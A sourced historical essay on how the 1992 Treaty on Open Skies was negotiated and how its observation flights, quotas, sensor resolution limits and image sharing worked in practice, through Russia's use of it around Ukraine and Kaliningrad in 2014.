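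On the second day the ministers issued a joint communiqué promising "maximum possible openness" and flights on a "reciprocal and equitable basis". The Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1991), a study for the US Congress, reports that the two superpowers understood these words differently. The Americans took equality to mean that everyone followed the same rules, and openness to mean access to territory and a free choice of sensors. Soviet officials took equality to mean similar capabilities, and openness to mean sharing the equipment and the pictures. Each interpretation suited the government that held it, because the side with better cameras would see more under identical rules. Most of the disputes over the next two years arose from this difference.

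### Whose aircraft would fly

NATO wanted the observing country to bring its own aircraft, so that its crew would know what the cameras could do and whether they were working. The Soviet Union wanted the host to supply the aircraft because it feared hidden sensors, as it had at Stockholm. Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, argued that sensors had become so small that inspectors could hardly find them. Soviet officials also complained about the cost of flying their own aircraft to North America.

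The Soviet Union suggested a common pool of aircraft as another solution. The smaller Warsaw Pact countries liked the idea because they did not want to depend on Soviet equipment, but NATO did not like it.

The eventual compromise was the *taxi option*, the observed state's right to supply the aircraft on which the foreign observers fly. Dunay and colleagues consider it decisive in winning over the Soviet military. A host that supplies the aircraft need not worry about hidden sensors, but the observers then have to worry that the host's cameras are poor or out of order. The United States and others therefore insisted that a taxi aircraft carry every sensor the treaty allowed, all working at the full permitted resolution. If the host did not use its right, the observers could bring their own aircraft or borrow one from a third country. Borrowing mattered to the many small states that had no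 suitable aircraft.

### Closed areas

NATO proposed that aircraft could fly anywhere except where flying was unsafe. By the end of the Ottawa round, the Eastern European delegations had accepted this, but the Soviet Union had not. It wanted to close some areas for national security and to set a minimum height for flights over nuclear power stations, chemical plants and large cities. A Soviet general said in an interview that almost all countries had zones closed to aircraft for safety, so it made no sense to exempt foreigners, and that his country also had regions closed to protect state secrets. The regions closed for secrecy were among those NATO most wanted to see.

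Soviet negotiators wanted to extend the flights to treaty members' military bases in other countries, such as the American bases in the Philippines. Bulganin had also raised foreign bases as an objection in 1955. NATO replied that the host countries would not be parties to the treaty and controlled their own airspace. Dunay and colleagues suspect that the demand may have come from Soviet officials who opposed Open Skies altogether. The Soviet side dropped the demand late in the talks.

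NATO got most of what it wanted on territory. The final treaty opens all of each member's land to observation, and a host country may restrict a flight only for safety, under the normal international rules for hazardous airspace. The State Department considered this so important that it stated four times in its analysis for the Senate that no country could close an area on security grounds.

The Soviet Union agreed to let foreigners photograph any part of the country in exchange for the taxi option, which let it choose the aircraft. It also gained the right to fly over the United States and Canada, which no other agreement offered and which Soviet strategists valued highly.

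Dunay and colleagues credit this trade to Baker and Shevardnadze, who met in the Siberian city of Irkutsk, but they date the meeting to August 1990 in one passage and early October in another. August is correct, because the Los Angeles Times' *Baker, Shevardnadze OK Cooperation in Asia; No Afghan Breakthrough* (1990) covered the end of the two-day meeting on 2 August. The October passage cites a talk that the head of the German delegation gave eleven years later.

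It is unclear how firm the Irkutsk bargain was. In July 1991 the Office of Technology Assessment, which used only unclassified sources, still listed both aircraft and closed areas as unresolved. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence and *The Open Skies Treaty* (1996), a report for Congress, both date Soviet acceptance of full territorial coverage to the negotiating session of November 1991. The 1996 report adds that the Soviet delegation made the use of Soviet aircraft its condition. Probably the two ministers agreed on an outline in August 1990 that Soviet negotiators did not formally offer for another fifteen months. Shevardnadze resigned in the meantime, in December 1990.

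### Sensors

The Western draft at Budapest listed cameras, infrared sensors, radar, air samplers, magnetometers, gravity meters and spectrometers. The Soviet Union at first wanted only cameras, of a standard type that everyone would use. Western officials told the Los Angeles Times that Moscow was insisting on less advanced technology so that NATO would have no advantage (*Soviet Objections Cloud Optimism for Early Accord on 'Open Skies'*).

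The ministers had agreed in Ottawa on equipment that would work "in all circumstances", but cameras do not work in the dark or through cloud. Relying on them would also have revealed less about a cloudy country than a sunny one. At Budapest the Soviet delegation therefore accepted synthetic aperture radar, which works at night and through cloud because it builds an image from radio echoes as the aircraft moves. But the delegation offered a radar resolution of only 10 metres, when most NATO states thought they needed 3. For cameras it offered 30 centimetres, and the West wanted 15.

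The negotiators eventually took the Western figure for radar and the Soviet one for cameras. The Soviet Union probably gave up less, because even at 3 metres radar shows buildings, airfields and ships but cannot reliably pick out a tank. Observers would still need a clear day to count vehicles.

Western governments also won approval for a heat-sensing scanner, which would help in northern winters, when daylight is short and weak. Russia refused a general category of electro-optical sensors, which record images digitally, because its own technology was behind, but it agreed to video cameras. Western delegations accepted this because digital cameras could still be added later if every party consented.

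The United States had secrets to protect too. It did not want classified equipment on board if foreign inspectors were going to search the aircraft before each flight, so it leaned towards commercially available sensors. It also considered easing its export restrictions so that Eastern European countries could buy them. This partly met the Soviet demand for equal technology.

### Who would receive the images

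The Soviet Union wanted the pictures shared more openly than NATO did. Under NATO's plan, each alliance would keep its pictures to itself. The Soviet Union wanted a single international centre to process all the pictures and make them available to every member. Karpov told reporters in Ottawa that "if information is not shared equally you cannot build confidence". The Soviet press also carried the complaint that the Americans meant to fly over other people's territory, collect information and "tuck it safely away".

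According to Wallner, Moscow's allies joined it in rejecting NATO's approach and asking for equal technology as well as equal access to the results.

NATO had two practical reasons for keeping the images from the country it had photographed. The country could study them to learn what its camouflage had failed to hide and then improve it, and the choice of places photographed might reveal what the observers were looking for. The second reason was weak, since the country would already know the flight's route.

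By July 1991 most delegations were moving towards sharing the raw images but not the analysis, and the treaty follows that plan. The observed country gets a copy of everything, and any other member can buy one. Each government does its own analysis, and there is no central agency. This arrangement is closer to the Soviet position than to NATO's, and it suited small countries, which could buy pictures from flights they could not afford to make. Only governments may have the images, and they may use them only for the purposes of the treaty.

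### Ottawa and Budapest

These compromises came too late for the first two rounds. The Soviet Union had arrived in Ottawa with a joint Warsaw Pact proposal, reached after a month of negotiations and several concessions to its allies. After presenting it, the Soviet Union returned to its own earlier position on some of the main issues. Its allies increasingly spoke for themselves, and some mediated between Moscow and Washington. A source close to the talks told the Los Angeles Times that the Soviet delegation seemed "somewhat isolated". Officials divided into four working groups, but only the group on legal matters produced results, on questions such as which languages to use for the official text.

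The organisers of the second round, in Budapest, had asked foreign ministers to keep 11 and 12 May free for a signing ceremony on the anniversary of Bush's speech, but the ceremony did not take place. The delegations made some progress, mainly because the Soviet Union accepted radar. The United States also began to give up the idea of an arrangement between two blocs. American officials had been meeting Eastern European leaders such as Vaclav Havel and Lech Walesa, and could see that the leaders' countries were voting with NATO and wanted Soviet troops to leave. By then it was plain that almost every country, including the Soviet Union's allies, mainly wanted to fly over the Soviet Union.

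An anniversary article by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, the successor to the CSCE, wrongly dates the Budapest round to September 1991. Hansard (1990), the official record of the British Parliament, records that a Foreign Office minister expressed disappointment on 13 June 1990 at the round's outcome. The other sources date the round to April and May 1990, though they differ by a day or more on its start and end. The error may come from confusing Budapest with a meeting in Vienna, where delegations gathered in September 1991.

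The failure had some benefit, because a treaty signed in May 1990 with NATO's ban on flights within an alliance would have been out of date within months. Dunay and colleagues point out that the negotiators could either have carried on as if nothing had changed in Europe or waited to see what was replacing the old order.

### The weapons beyond the Urals

The same 23 governments were also in Vienna negotiating the CFE Treaty, which would limit tanks, artillery and other conventional forces in Europe. After Budapest, the United States and Canada tried to add aerial inspection to this treaty, arguing that aircraft could replace 25 to 30 per cent of the inspections on the ground. Britain and West Germany feared that raising such a complicated subject so late would delay the treaty. NATO nevertheless presented a proposal on 14 June 1990, and the Warsaw Pact followed with its own on 7 August.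 Neither proposal covered who would supply the aircraft or what sensors they would carry, the questions on which the delegations in Budapest had just failed to agree.

The CFE Treaty provided for aerial inspections after 40 months of arms reductions, but its negotiators gave up on settling the terms and left them to be worked out later. Until those inspections began, inspectors could ask the host to fly them over a site in its helicopter for no more than an hour.

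The governments exchanged figures for their forces the day before their leaders signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in Paris on 19 November 1990. The Soviet total was surprisingly low. The treaty applied only from the Atlantic to the Urals, and the Soviet Union had moved thousands of weapons east of the mountains. It had also reassigned three army divisions to the naval infantry, which it claimed the treaty did not cover.

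| Weapons the Soviet Union moved out of the treaty area | Number |
|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 16,400 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 15,900 |
| Artillery pieces | 25,000 |
| Total | 57,300 |

The tanks that had gone east came to more than four fifths of the 20,000 that the CFE treaty allowed each alliance in the whole area. CFE inspectors could not follow them there, and although American satellites could, most of the treaty's other members had no such satellites.

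The quarrel took more than half a year to resolve. In June 1991 the Soviet Union promised not to build a strategic reserve from these weapons or store them in a way that would allow their quick return, and agreed to report how many there were and where. Other governments still had no right to inspect them on the ground. But Open Skies aircraft would be able to fly over Siberia as well as Europe, so a Hungarian or Dutch crew could photograph the depots and compare the number of tanks parked outside with the Soviet figures. Checking on the weapons beyond the Urals gave the flights a definite task, which Bush's proposal had lacked.

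The Soviet threat to Western Europe was shrinking, which made the NATO allies more willing to compromise, while the missing weapons gave them a stronger reason to want a treaty. Over the following year they softened their position on sharing images, sensor performance and who would supply the aircraft.

### From Hungary and Romania to the coup

In May 1991, during the long break in the main talks, Hungary and Romania signed their own Open Skies agreement, under which each would accept four flights a year. Both had been in the Warsaw Pact, and NATO's original plan would not have let them inspect each other, but the two neighbours evidently thought they needed reassurance. Their agreement also showed that governments could work out and sign a complete set of rules. It was easier to reach than the main treaty, though, because neither country was a superpower with advanced sensors or a large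 nuclear force to protect.

That summer the German foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, wrote to his Soviet counterpart to suggest restarting the multilateral talks. Germany was taking over the presidency of the Western European Union (WEU), a defence organisation that did not include the United States, and Genscher wrote on its behalf. Dunay and colleagues think this was well judged, because Moscow found the WEU easier to deal with than NATO and Genscher had earned some trust there during the negotiations on German reunification.

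The letter helped reopen discussions, but the positions remained far apart. In July, the Office of Technology Assessment wrote that the talks were stalled and that the Soviet Union did not appear ready for the openness the West wanted.

On 19 August 1991 Soviet hardliners, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, tried to seize power from Gorbachev, but failed within three days. When delegations met in Vienna in early September for exploratory talks, the Soviet negotiators had no new instructions, but they were so sure they would get them that they acted as if they already had. Much of the informal discussion was about where the Soviets might compromise. The Soviet representative did not object to finishing by March 1992, when a CSCE meeting was due to open in Helsinki.

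In 1990 the Soviet Union offered to accept 15 flights a year over its territory, and later 25. After the coup it agreed to 52, the number the United States had asked for.

### The last months in Vienna

The formal talks resumed in November, and the Soviet Union accepted that its whole territory would be open. By Christmas the delegations had drafted about a third of the treaty. They had agreed on how countries would designate aircraft and what would happen if a crew left its planned route, but not on sensors or the sharing of images.

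Then the Soviet Union broke up. Russia took over its seat, but the treaty also needed Belarus and Ukraine, because their airspace lies between Russia and the rest of Europe. Neither had joined the CSCE yet, and one delegation objected to admitting them to the talks until they had. The Canadian chair suspended the formal session and continued the talks informally until CSCE ministers met in Prague in January 1992. Belarus and Ukraine joined the CSCE there and could then take their places in Vienna.

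Neutral countries such as Sweden and Switzerland now asked to join, since one of the two alliances no longer existed. Greece and Turkey were arguing over whether to admit Cyprus. The negotiators postponed most of these decisions. The other former Soviet republics could join at any time, but any other CSCE state could join only after the treaty took effect, and only if every member agreed. The foreign ministers signed the treaty in Helsinki on 24 March 1992, as planned.

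### Technical work and political change

Politics seems to have determined whether there would be a treaty, and technical work seems to have determined much of its content. The importance of each varied from dispute to dispute.

| Dispute | When the negotiators settled it | Whose opening position the result resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Closed areas | November 1991 | NATO's |
| Aircraft | By Christmas 1991 | The Soviet Union's |
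| Images | Early 1992 | Mostly the Soviet Union's |
| Sensors | Early 1992, except for how to test resolution | Some of each |

The history of the taxi option suggests that the delegations had a workable solution well before they could agree on it. In March 1990, a week after the Ottawa round, the newspaper *Izvestiya* published an interview in which Karpov proposed that each host choose between its own aircraft with standard equipment, a third country's and the observers'. The treaty provides very nearly that, but the delegations could not agree on it for more than eighteen months because the Soviet Union still wanted closed areas and NATO still wanted its own aircraft. James Goodby of the Hoover Institution makes a similar point in his endorsement of Peter Jones's history of the negotiations, writing that officials in both capitals seemed unable or unwilling to act on the new facts, while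 their political leaders were ready to.

Dunay and colleagues go further and write that the coup "changed everything", which probably gives it slightly too much credit. *Open Skies ready for takeoff*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* from the winter before the signing, says that the Soviets broke the deadlock by responding to Western concessions. NATO had begun making those concessions before August, and Genscher had already written his letter. Moscow might eventually have responded without the coup, but there is little sign that it was about to, and its sudden flexibility in September is hard to explain without the coup.

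Technical preparation mattered more once the Soviet Union was willing. The delegations needed only about four months from November to finish the treaty, partly because they had argued over the same questions since Ottawa and knew which answers the others could accept. Both sides had agreed to limit cameras to a resolution no finer than 30 centimetres, but the experts still could not agree in time on how a host would check that a foreign camera met the limit. They passed the problem to the Open Skies Consultative Commission, the body of treaty parties that settles technical rules and disputes by consensus. It spent the rest of 1992 on the question and, to the surprise of many observers, adopted a different definition of resolution from the one the ministers had signed.

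## How an observation flight worked under the treaty

Under the Treaty on Open Skies, a government could photograph another country from the air only within annual quotas. Each party has a passive quota of flights it must accept and an active quota of flights it may make. An annex to the official text published by the Government of Canada (1992) sets the passive quotas. The United States had to accept up to 42 flights a year, as did Russia and Belarus, which shared one quota as a group. Germany, France, Britain, Italy, Turkey, Canada and Ukraine had 12 each, and Portugal had two. The Soviet Union had been ready to accept 52 flights after the coup, slightly fewer than the combined 54 for Russia, Belarus and Ukraine.

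### Who could fly over whom

A party's active quota cannot exceed its passive quota, so no government can fly over its neighbours freely while accepting few flights itself. For the first few years after the treaty took effect, each party had to accept only 75 per cent of its full quota. The annex allocates the flights for the opening period.

| Party | Full passive quota | Limit in the first years | Flights over it in the first distribution | Flights it could make over others |
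|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 42 | 31 | 4 | 9, one shared with Canada |
| Russia and Belarus | 42 | 31 | 28 | 26 |
| Ukraine | 12 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Germany | 12 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Hungary | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The first distribution contained 89 flights, and 37 of them were over Russia, Belarus or Ukraine. Dunay and colleagues report that dividing the flights was difficult because almost every party wanted to fly over Russia and Ukraine. The likely reasons are that these two countries had inherited most of the Soviet forces and that no other agreement let foreigners look for the tanks that had gone beyond the Urals. NATO members had little reason to inspect one another, and none of them used a flight to do so. All four flights over the United States went to Russia and Belarus. Poland received one flight over Russia and Belarus, which NATO's plan of 1989 would have ruled out.

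Another rule stops one country from making most of the flights over another. A party may use no more than half of its own active quota on a single country, and no more than half of that country's passive quota. Germany's active and passive quotas were both 12 flights a year, so it could make at most six over Russia, and no other country could make more than six over Germany.

The annex also limits how far each flight can go, since a quota would mean little if one aircraft could criss-cross a country for days. A flight could cover up to 5,000 kilometres from Kubinka, near Moscow, 6,500 from Magadan in the far east, and 1,200 in Germany.

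### From notice to take-off

Suppose Germany used one of its flights over Russia. The days and times below are invented, but they fit the limits in the *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992).

| Time | Step | Limit in the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 09:00 | Germany notifies Russia and all the other parties | At least 72 hours before arrival |
| Tuesday, 09:00 | Russia has replied and said whether it will supply the aircraft | Within 24 hours of the notice |
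| Thursday, 09:00 | The German team arrives | The 96-hour limit starts |
| Thursday, 15:00 | The Germans hand over their mission plan | After arrival |
| Thursday, 19:00 | Russia accepts the plan or proposes changes | Within 4 hours |
| Thursday, 23:00 | The two sides agree on the plan | Within 8 hours of receiving it |
| Friday, 11:00 | Russia finishes inspecting the aircraft | At least 4 hours before take-off |
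| Friday, 15:00 | Take-off | At least 24 hours after the plan |
| Monday, 09:00 | The flight must be over | 96 hours after arrival |
| Tuesday, 09:00 | The team must have left | Within 24 hours of the end of the flight |

The first notice names the team and gives the approximate length of the flight, but not the route. The Congressional Research Service (2016) points out that three days' notice gives the host time to suspend sensitive exercises. NATO had wanted only 16 hours' notice in 1989. But a host cannot easily refuse a flight in private, because all the other parties know about it. It may prohibit a flight that breaks the treaty's rules, but it must then send every party a written explanation within seven days, and the flight does not count against the observers' quota.

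Russia's reply determines which aircraft is used. If Russia uses the taxi option, the Germans fly on a Russian aircraft, which must carry the full set of permitted sensors and be able to fly at least half the planned distance without refuelling. The range requirement prevents a host from spoiling the flight by offering an aircraft with small fuel tanks. During the first few years, a single panoramic camera or a pair of framing cameras could replace the full set of sensors.

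If Russia does not use this right, Germany can bring its own aircraft or borrow one. Nine parties, including Canada, France and Italy, share a pod containing five imaging devices and take turns attaching it to their own aircraft, according to the OSCE's anniversary article.

When a German aircraft arrives, Russian officials check that the sensor openings are covered. Only someone outside the aircraft can remove the covers, so the crew cannot have taken pictures on the way in. The officials then search for forbidden equipment, using only tools on an agreed list. The Open Skies Consultative Commission formally decided in June 1992 to add a volt-ohm meter to that list.

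The search must end four hours before take-off, so the host cannot keep the aircraft on the ground by continuing to look. Russia can also ask for a demonstration flight over a calibration target, a set of painted bars on the ground, to check that the cameras are no sharper than the treaty allows. If it does, the Germans get up to 24 extra hours, so the test does not use up time they need for the observation flight. If the aircraft is Russian, the Germans inspect the sensors and can ask for the demonstration, because their concern is that the cameras may be too weak.

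The German mission plan may include any point in Russia. The Russians can propose changes because of bad weather, problems at an airfield or a breach of the rules, but the Germans must still be able to observe every point in their plan. Without this condition, a host could hide a secret site by declaring the air above it dangerous. If the route crosses a firing range, for example, Russia can pause the firing or suggest another height, route or time. If the two sides cannot agree within eight hours, the Germans can go home without losing a flight from their quota.

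The Russians learn the route at least 24 hours before take-off, as in NATO's 1989 plan. They can hide tanks in that time, but Dunay and colleagues think the flight keeps some element of surprise.

The 96-hour limit keeps a foreign team's visit short. The team must wait 24 of those hours after submitting its mission plan, which leaves at most 72 hours for the flight, including stops for fuel and rest. The host does not have to accept a second observation flight during the same period.

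### In the air

The aircraft must fly directly between the points in the plan, in the order given. It may not circle over one place or keep returning to it, which would let the crew watch a military exercise develop. If the observers supplied the aircraft, the host can put two monitors and an interpreter on board, plus one monitor for each sensor control station.

Bad weather may force the crew to leave the planned route, and a dishonest crew could use bad weather as an excuse to fly somewhere else. The host can therefore have all the sensors switched off if the aircraft goes more than 50 kilometres off course. The host can also forbid the use of any sensor below that sensor's minimum height.

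Observation flights have priority over ordinary air traffic, so a host country cannot delay one by citing heavy traffic. During a trial flight over Frankfurt, the airport stopped all other flights for about an hour and a half. Dunay and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen again.

The crew may view live images to check that the sensors are working, but may not transmit them. Dunay and colleagues explain that this ban prevents an attacker from using the images almost immediately to aim weapons. At least a day passes before the observers receive the developed film. The delay protects a column of tanks, which can move in that time, but not the fixed targets that had worried Soviet officials in 1955.

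### Film, copies and bills

After the plane lands, someone could still swap a roll of film or spoil it during processing, so officials from both countries watch as the rolls go into sealed containers. The observers decide whether the host will develop the film within three days or their own side will do it within ten days of their leaving the country. The side not developing the film can send two officials to watch the containers being opened and follow every step. The laboratory also develops a test strip with 21 shades of grey. If the shades come out wrong, the processing is probably at fault.

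When the aircraft carries only one camera of a kind, the observers keep the original negative and the host gets a copy. When it carries two of the same kind, there are two originals, and the party that did not supply the aircraft chooses first. Whoever loads the film gains nothing by putting poor film in one of the cameras, because they cannot know which roll the other side will take.

The observers may keep their images only if the flight counts against the quotas. Without this rule, a crew could photograph what it had come to see, cut the flight short because of a technical fault and ask to fly again.

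Within seven days of leaving the observed country, the observers send every party a report with the route, the weather and the times when each sensor was working. Any party can then order copies of the sensor data from the observers, specifying the sensor and the part of the flight it wants, and must tell the observed country about its order. Iceland and Portugal did not ask for any flights in the first distribution, but they could still buy photographs of Russia.

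The parties also had to stop hosts from making flights too expensive. *Verdrag inzake het open luchtruim, met bijlagen* (2002), published in the Tractatenblad, the Dutch government's treaty series, contains the Commission's decision on costs. A host could charge visitors no more than 75 ECUs (the euro's predecessor) per person per day for food and lodging. Fuel could cost no more than the lowest commercial price at Cologne airport. For copies of images, the Commission required only a "fair and reasonable price" agreed between the buyer and seller.

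### The permitted sensors

The treaty allows four types of sensor and limits the ground resolution of each.

| Sensor | Finest resolution allowed | How it records | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panoramic and framing cameras | 30 cm | Black-and-white film | One panoramic camera and three framing cameras |
| Video cameras | 30 cm | Magnetic tape | None on number |
| Infrared line scanner | 50 cm | Film or magnetic tape | One device; before 2006, only if both countries agreed |
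| Synthetic aperture radar | 3 m | Magnetic tape | One side of the aircraft at a time, in a strip up to 25 km wide |

The treaty allows only types of sensor that all the parties can buy commercially, so no country can use secret equipment to learn more from its flights than the others can from theirs.

### How high a camera must fly

A camera records finer detail from lower down, so the 30-centimetre resolution limit sets a minimum height for the aircraft. That height depends on the camera's lens and film.

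Photographic engineers measure sharpness with pairs of lines, each consisting of a dark bar and the light gap beside it. The width on the ground of the narrowest pair that a camera can record is:

ground distance per line pair = height / (focal length × film resolution)

A hypothetical camera might have a 152 mm lens and film that can record 40 line pairs per millimetre, so each line pair takes up 0.025 mm on the film. At a height of 1,824 metres, which is 12,000 times the focal length of the lens, everything on the ground appears 12,000 times smaller on the film. Each line pair therefore corresponds to 30 cm on the ground. If the limit applied to a whole line pair, this camera could fly no lower than about 1,800 metres.

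The ministers who signed the treaty had agreed to something close to that. Their text defines resolution as the smallest distance between two objects that a viewer can distinguish, which Dunay and colleagues identify as the traditional definition. But on 29 June 1992 the Commission decided to measure the width of a single bar. A bar is only half of a line pair, so a limit of 30 cm per bar is equivalent to about 60 cm on the traditional definition. The same camera now reaches the limit at twice the height:

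0.60 m × 152 mm × 40 line pairs per mm = 3,648 m

Under the change, a camera can meet the 30-centimetre standard from about 3,600 metres, but the crew may not use it any lower. Each photograph covers four times the area, with half as much detail in each direction. Dunay and colleagues say that an analyst can still find vehicles and tell a car from a truck or a tank. But Western governments had first asked for 15 centimetres. If they meant the traditional definition, the photographs were four times as coarse as they had wanted.

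The Commission does not rely on a manufacturer's figures for the lens and film. The aircraft photographs the calibration target at least five times, and analysts calculate a minimum height from each pass and take the average. The formula for one pass is:

minimum height = *H* × (30 / *L*) × (0.4 / *K*)^0.45

Here *H* is the height of the aircraft, and *L* is the width in centimetres of the narrowest bars that analysts can tell apart on the negative. *K* measures the contrast between the dark and light bars. Its standard value of 0.4 corresponds to an object about 2.3 times as bright as its background, or the reverse.

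The formula gives the same answer for the illustrative camera. From 1,824 metres, the narrowest line pair it can resolve is 30 cm wide, so each bar is 15 cm wide. With a contrast of 0.4, the minimum height is 1,824 × 30/15, or 3,648 metres.

The contrast term matters because the host provides the target. A camera can distinguish narrower bars when they are black and white than when they are two similar greys. Without a correction, a host could paint a high-contrast target, making every visiting camera seem sharper than it was in normal use and forcing it to fly higher. Suppose that from 2,000 metres a camera distinguishes bars 25 cm wide on a target with a contrast of 0.5. The correction would lower its minimum height from 2,400 metres to about 2,170.

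Real cameras probably perform worse than the illustrative one, because film records fewer lines when the contrast is low. Another decision in the Tractatenblad required the framing cameras on a host's aircraft to achieve a ground resolution of 30 cm, by the Commission's method, at a height somewhere between 1,000 and 2,600 metres. The panoramic camera had to achieve it from at least 8,000 metres, with a field of view of at least 93 degrees, which over flat ground gives a strip about 17 kilometres wide. These requirements prevented a host from supplying a camera so weak that the aircraft had to fly low and photograph only a narrow strip. Even so, a 5,000-kilometre flight with this panoramic camera would cover only about half of one per cent of Russia, so the observers had to choose their route carefully.

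### Keeping to the height

The crew then has to apply the minimum height to ground that is rarely flat. The Open Skies Consultative Commission's *Methodology for Calculating the Minimum Permissible Flight Altitude* (1994) sets out the calculation. For each leg of the route, planners take the elevation of the highest ground under the aircraft, add the camera's minimum height, and then correct for temperature and air pressure, which both affect the altimeter.

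If the minimum height above the ground is 2,170 metres and the highest hill is 500 metres above sea level, the aircraft must fly at 2,670 metres above sea level. Over a valley 100 metres above sea level, it will be 2,570 metres from the ground, and the resolution will be about 36 cm. Observers therefore lose some detail in hilly country. Air traffic rules may also require the aircraft to fly at a standard altitude slightly above or below the calculated one. The Commission accepted this as long as the resolution stayed within 5 cm of the limit.

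### Changing the rules

The Consultative Commission had made 21 decisions by the end of October 1995, more than six years before the treaty took effect. It deals with complaints about compliance, and it can also admit new members, approve new types of sensor and change how the parties share costs and images. These changes do not count as amendments to the treaty, which every party would have to approve and ratify. That makes it much easier to replace old equipment, but the Commission works by consensus, so any government can still block a change.

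The Commission also redistributes the active quotas every year. The negotiators foresaw possible disputes, so if the parties cannot agree on one country's share within three weeks, the treaty keeps that country's distribution from the year before. Flights still stopped in 2018, when Georgia refused to accept any distribution that included a Russian flight over its territory. BITS (2018), a research centre in Berlin, reports that the dispute held up the flights until the following year.

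## What the treaty achieved and how it declined

The Treaty on Open Skies took almost ten years to come into force. It needed twenty ratifications, including those of Canada and Hungary, which kept the treaty documents, and of every party that had to accept eight or more flights a year. This rule ensured that the treaty could not start without Russia, the country that nearly everyone wanted to photograph, but it also let any large party delay the treaty for all the others by not ratifying. By mid-1995, 22 governments had ratified, and only the ratifications of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine were still needed.

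### Moscow and Kyiv

Dunay and colleagues describe strong opposition in the Russian military, where officers remembered the American spy flights of the 1950s and feared more of them. The deadlock between President Boris Yeltsin and the Duma, the lower house of parliament, was a bigger obstacle. Yeltsin submitted the treaty in September 1994, but the Duma did not ratify it until 18 April 2001, more than a year after he had resigned. Washington did little to speed up ratification. It was more concerned with getting Russia to ratify START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, and this made Open Skies seem less important in Moscow too.

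Some Ukrainian officials also worried about espionage, but the main concern in Kyiv was money. Ukraine would have to prepare airfields for foreign crews. It also doubted that it could afford to make all the flights it was entitled to, but this worry was misplaced because no party has to use its active quota. Parliament ratified the treaty in March 2000. Dunay and colleagues count two failed attempts before that, in 1996 and 1998, while Dunay counts three in his earlier article. The delay mattered little as long as Russia had not ratified either.

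In 2001, analysts working for the Duma saw the flights very differently from the Soviet government of 1955. According to Dunay, they calculated that the treaty would increase what Russia knew about the United States and NATO, and that the additional images would make up 6 to 7 per cent of all the information Russia collected. Russian satellites took coarser pictures than American ones, so images with a resolution of 30 to 60 centimetres were especially useful. The analysts also hoped Russia would earn money by leasing its aircraft to countries that had none. Belarus ratified two weeks after Russia, and the treaty entered into force on 1 January 2002.

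### What the trial flights accomplished

Governments had meanwhile been making trial flights without a treaty in force. Dunay and colleagues count nearly 400 between 1992 and the end of 2001, and Dunay's article gives more than 400. Eighteen countries supplied aircraft, and every signatory except Iceland and Kyrgyzstan took part.

The crews followed the treaty's rules closely and tried out most of the permitted sensors. While the Consultative Commission was deciding how to test a camera's resolution, the crews were learning how to inspect an aircraft, agree on a route and share the film. Russia took part more often after 1997, well before the Duma voted. Most countries set up permanent Open Skies units in their defence ministries. As a result, the parties needed only seven months after the treaty took effect to certify their first aircraft, and official flights began in August 2002.

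Crews used some trial flights for non-military purposes, photographing the flooding of the river Oder in 1997 and hurricane damage in Central America in 1998. Other trial flights showed Bosnia and Herzegovina, which had recently been through a war, how aircraft could help monitor a peace settlement. Eight countries, including Bosnia in 2003, joined the treaty between 2002 and 2005, bringing the total to 34.

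Hosts could decline the trial flights without breaking any obligation, so the flights could not test whether a government would accept one it did not want.

### Who flew over whom

The OSCE counted 1,000 flights in the treaty's first eleven years, and the Congressional Research Service reports a total of 1,500 by October 2019. Bell and Wier (2019), in *Open Skies Treaty*, report more than 500 flights over Russia by the United States and its allies. The United States flew over Russia nearly three times as often as Russia flew over the United States.

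In 2017, the last normal year before the dispute over Georgia stopped the flights, the parties made about 100. Spitzer (2018), in *The Open Skies Treaty as a transparency regime*, gives the main figures:

| Observer | Flights in 2017 | Over whom |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 42 | Almost all NATO members, including 7 flights over the United States |
| United States | 16 | Russia and Belarus |
| Ukraine | 11 | 8 over Western countries, 3 shared flights over Russia |

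One of the Russian flights that year passed near the White House, the Capitol and the Pentagon. It alarmed people in Washington until they learned that it had permission.

The treaty dropped NATO's 1989 ban on inspecting allies, but NATO members agreed among themselves, at American suggestion, not to fly over one another. Hungary and Romania had to end their 1991 Open Skies agreement once they joined the alliance.

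Countries used the flights for different purposes. Poland wanted to see Russian forces in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. The Baltic states made their one flight a year over the nearest Russian military district. The United States and Russia photographed each other's missile sites to supplement their satellites. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had little interest in the pictures and took part mainly to support the treaty.

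Two of the hardest-won compromises of 1990 to 1992 mattered less in practice than the negotiators had expected. The Congressional Research Service reports that observers usually brought their own aircraft, despite the "taxi option" that let the host country supply the plane. All flights up to 2018 were made in daylight, and by the end of 2021 the parties were still not using the infrared scanners and radar that Western governments had insisted on.

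### Ukraine in 2014 and 2018

The best-documented use of the treaty in a crisis came in 2014, after Russia had seized Crimea and fighting had begun in eastern Ukraine. Spitzer reports that Western states made about twenty flights over the Russian side of the border between April and July. Ukraine also invited flights over its own side. Russia continued to accept observers when it had good reason to keep them away, which is probably the strongest evidence that the legal obligation influenced its behavior.

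Bell and Wier explain why the photographs were useful even to the United States, whose satellites could see more. Before showing an ally a satellite image, a government must decide whether to reveal a secret capability. Open Skies images were not classified, so European governments could share them immediately. Both sides had also watched over the film or data from the moment the crew recorded it, so Russia could hardly claim that the images were forged.

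In December 2018 the United States and Ukraine used the treaty again for a flight after Russian forces attacked Ukrainian naval vessels near the Sea of Azov. Arms Control Today's *Russia Officially Leaves Open Skies Treaty* dates the flight to 2014, but the 2018 date is almost certainly right because it comes from Bell and Wier, who were writing within weeks of the flight.

The unarmed observation aircraft could not enter the war zone, and none flew over Crimea. Russia offered in May 2014 to let crews include Crimea in flights over Russia, but the other parties refused because accepting would have implied that Crimea was Russian. These accounts include no decision that the photographs changed. The photographs gave governments evidence they could share about Russian forces, but did not deter Russia from using those forces.

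### Kaliningrad

In 2014 a Polish crew flew back and forth across Kaliningrad. Russia said that such flights disrupted civilian air traffic over the small region, and it limited later flights there to 500 kilometres. The United States replied that the treaty contains no such limit and Russia had no right to add one.

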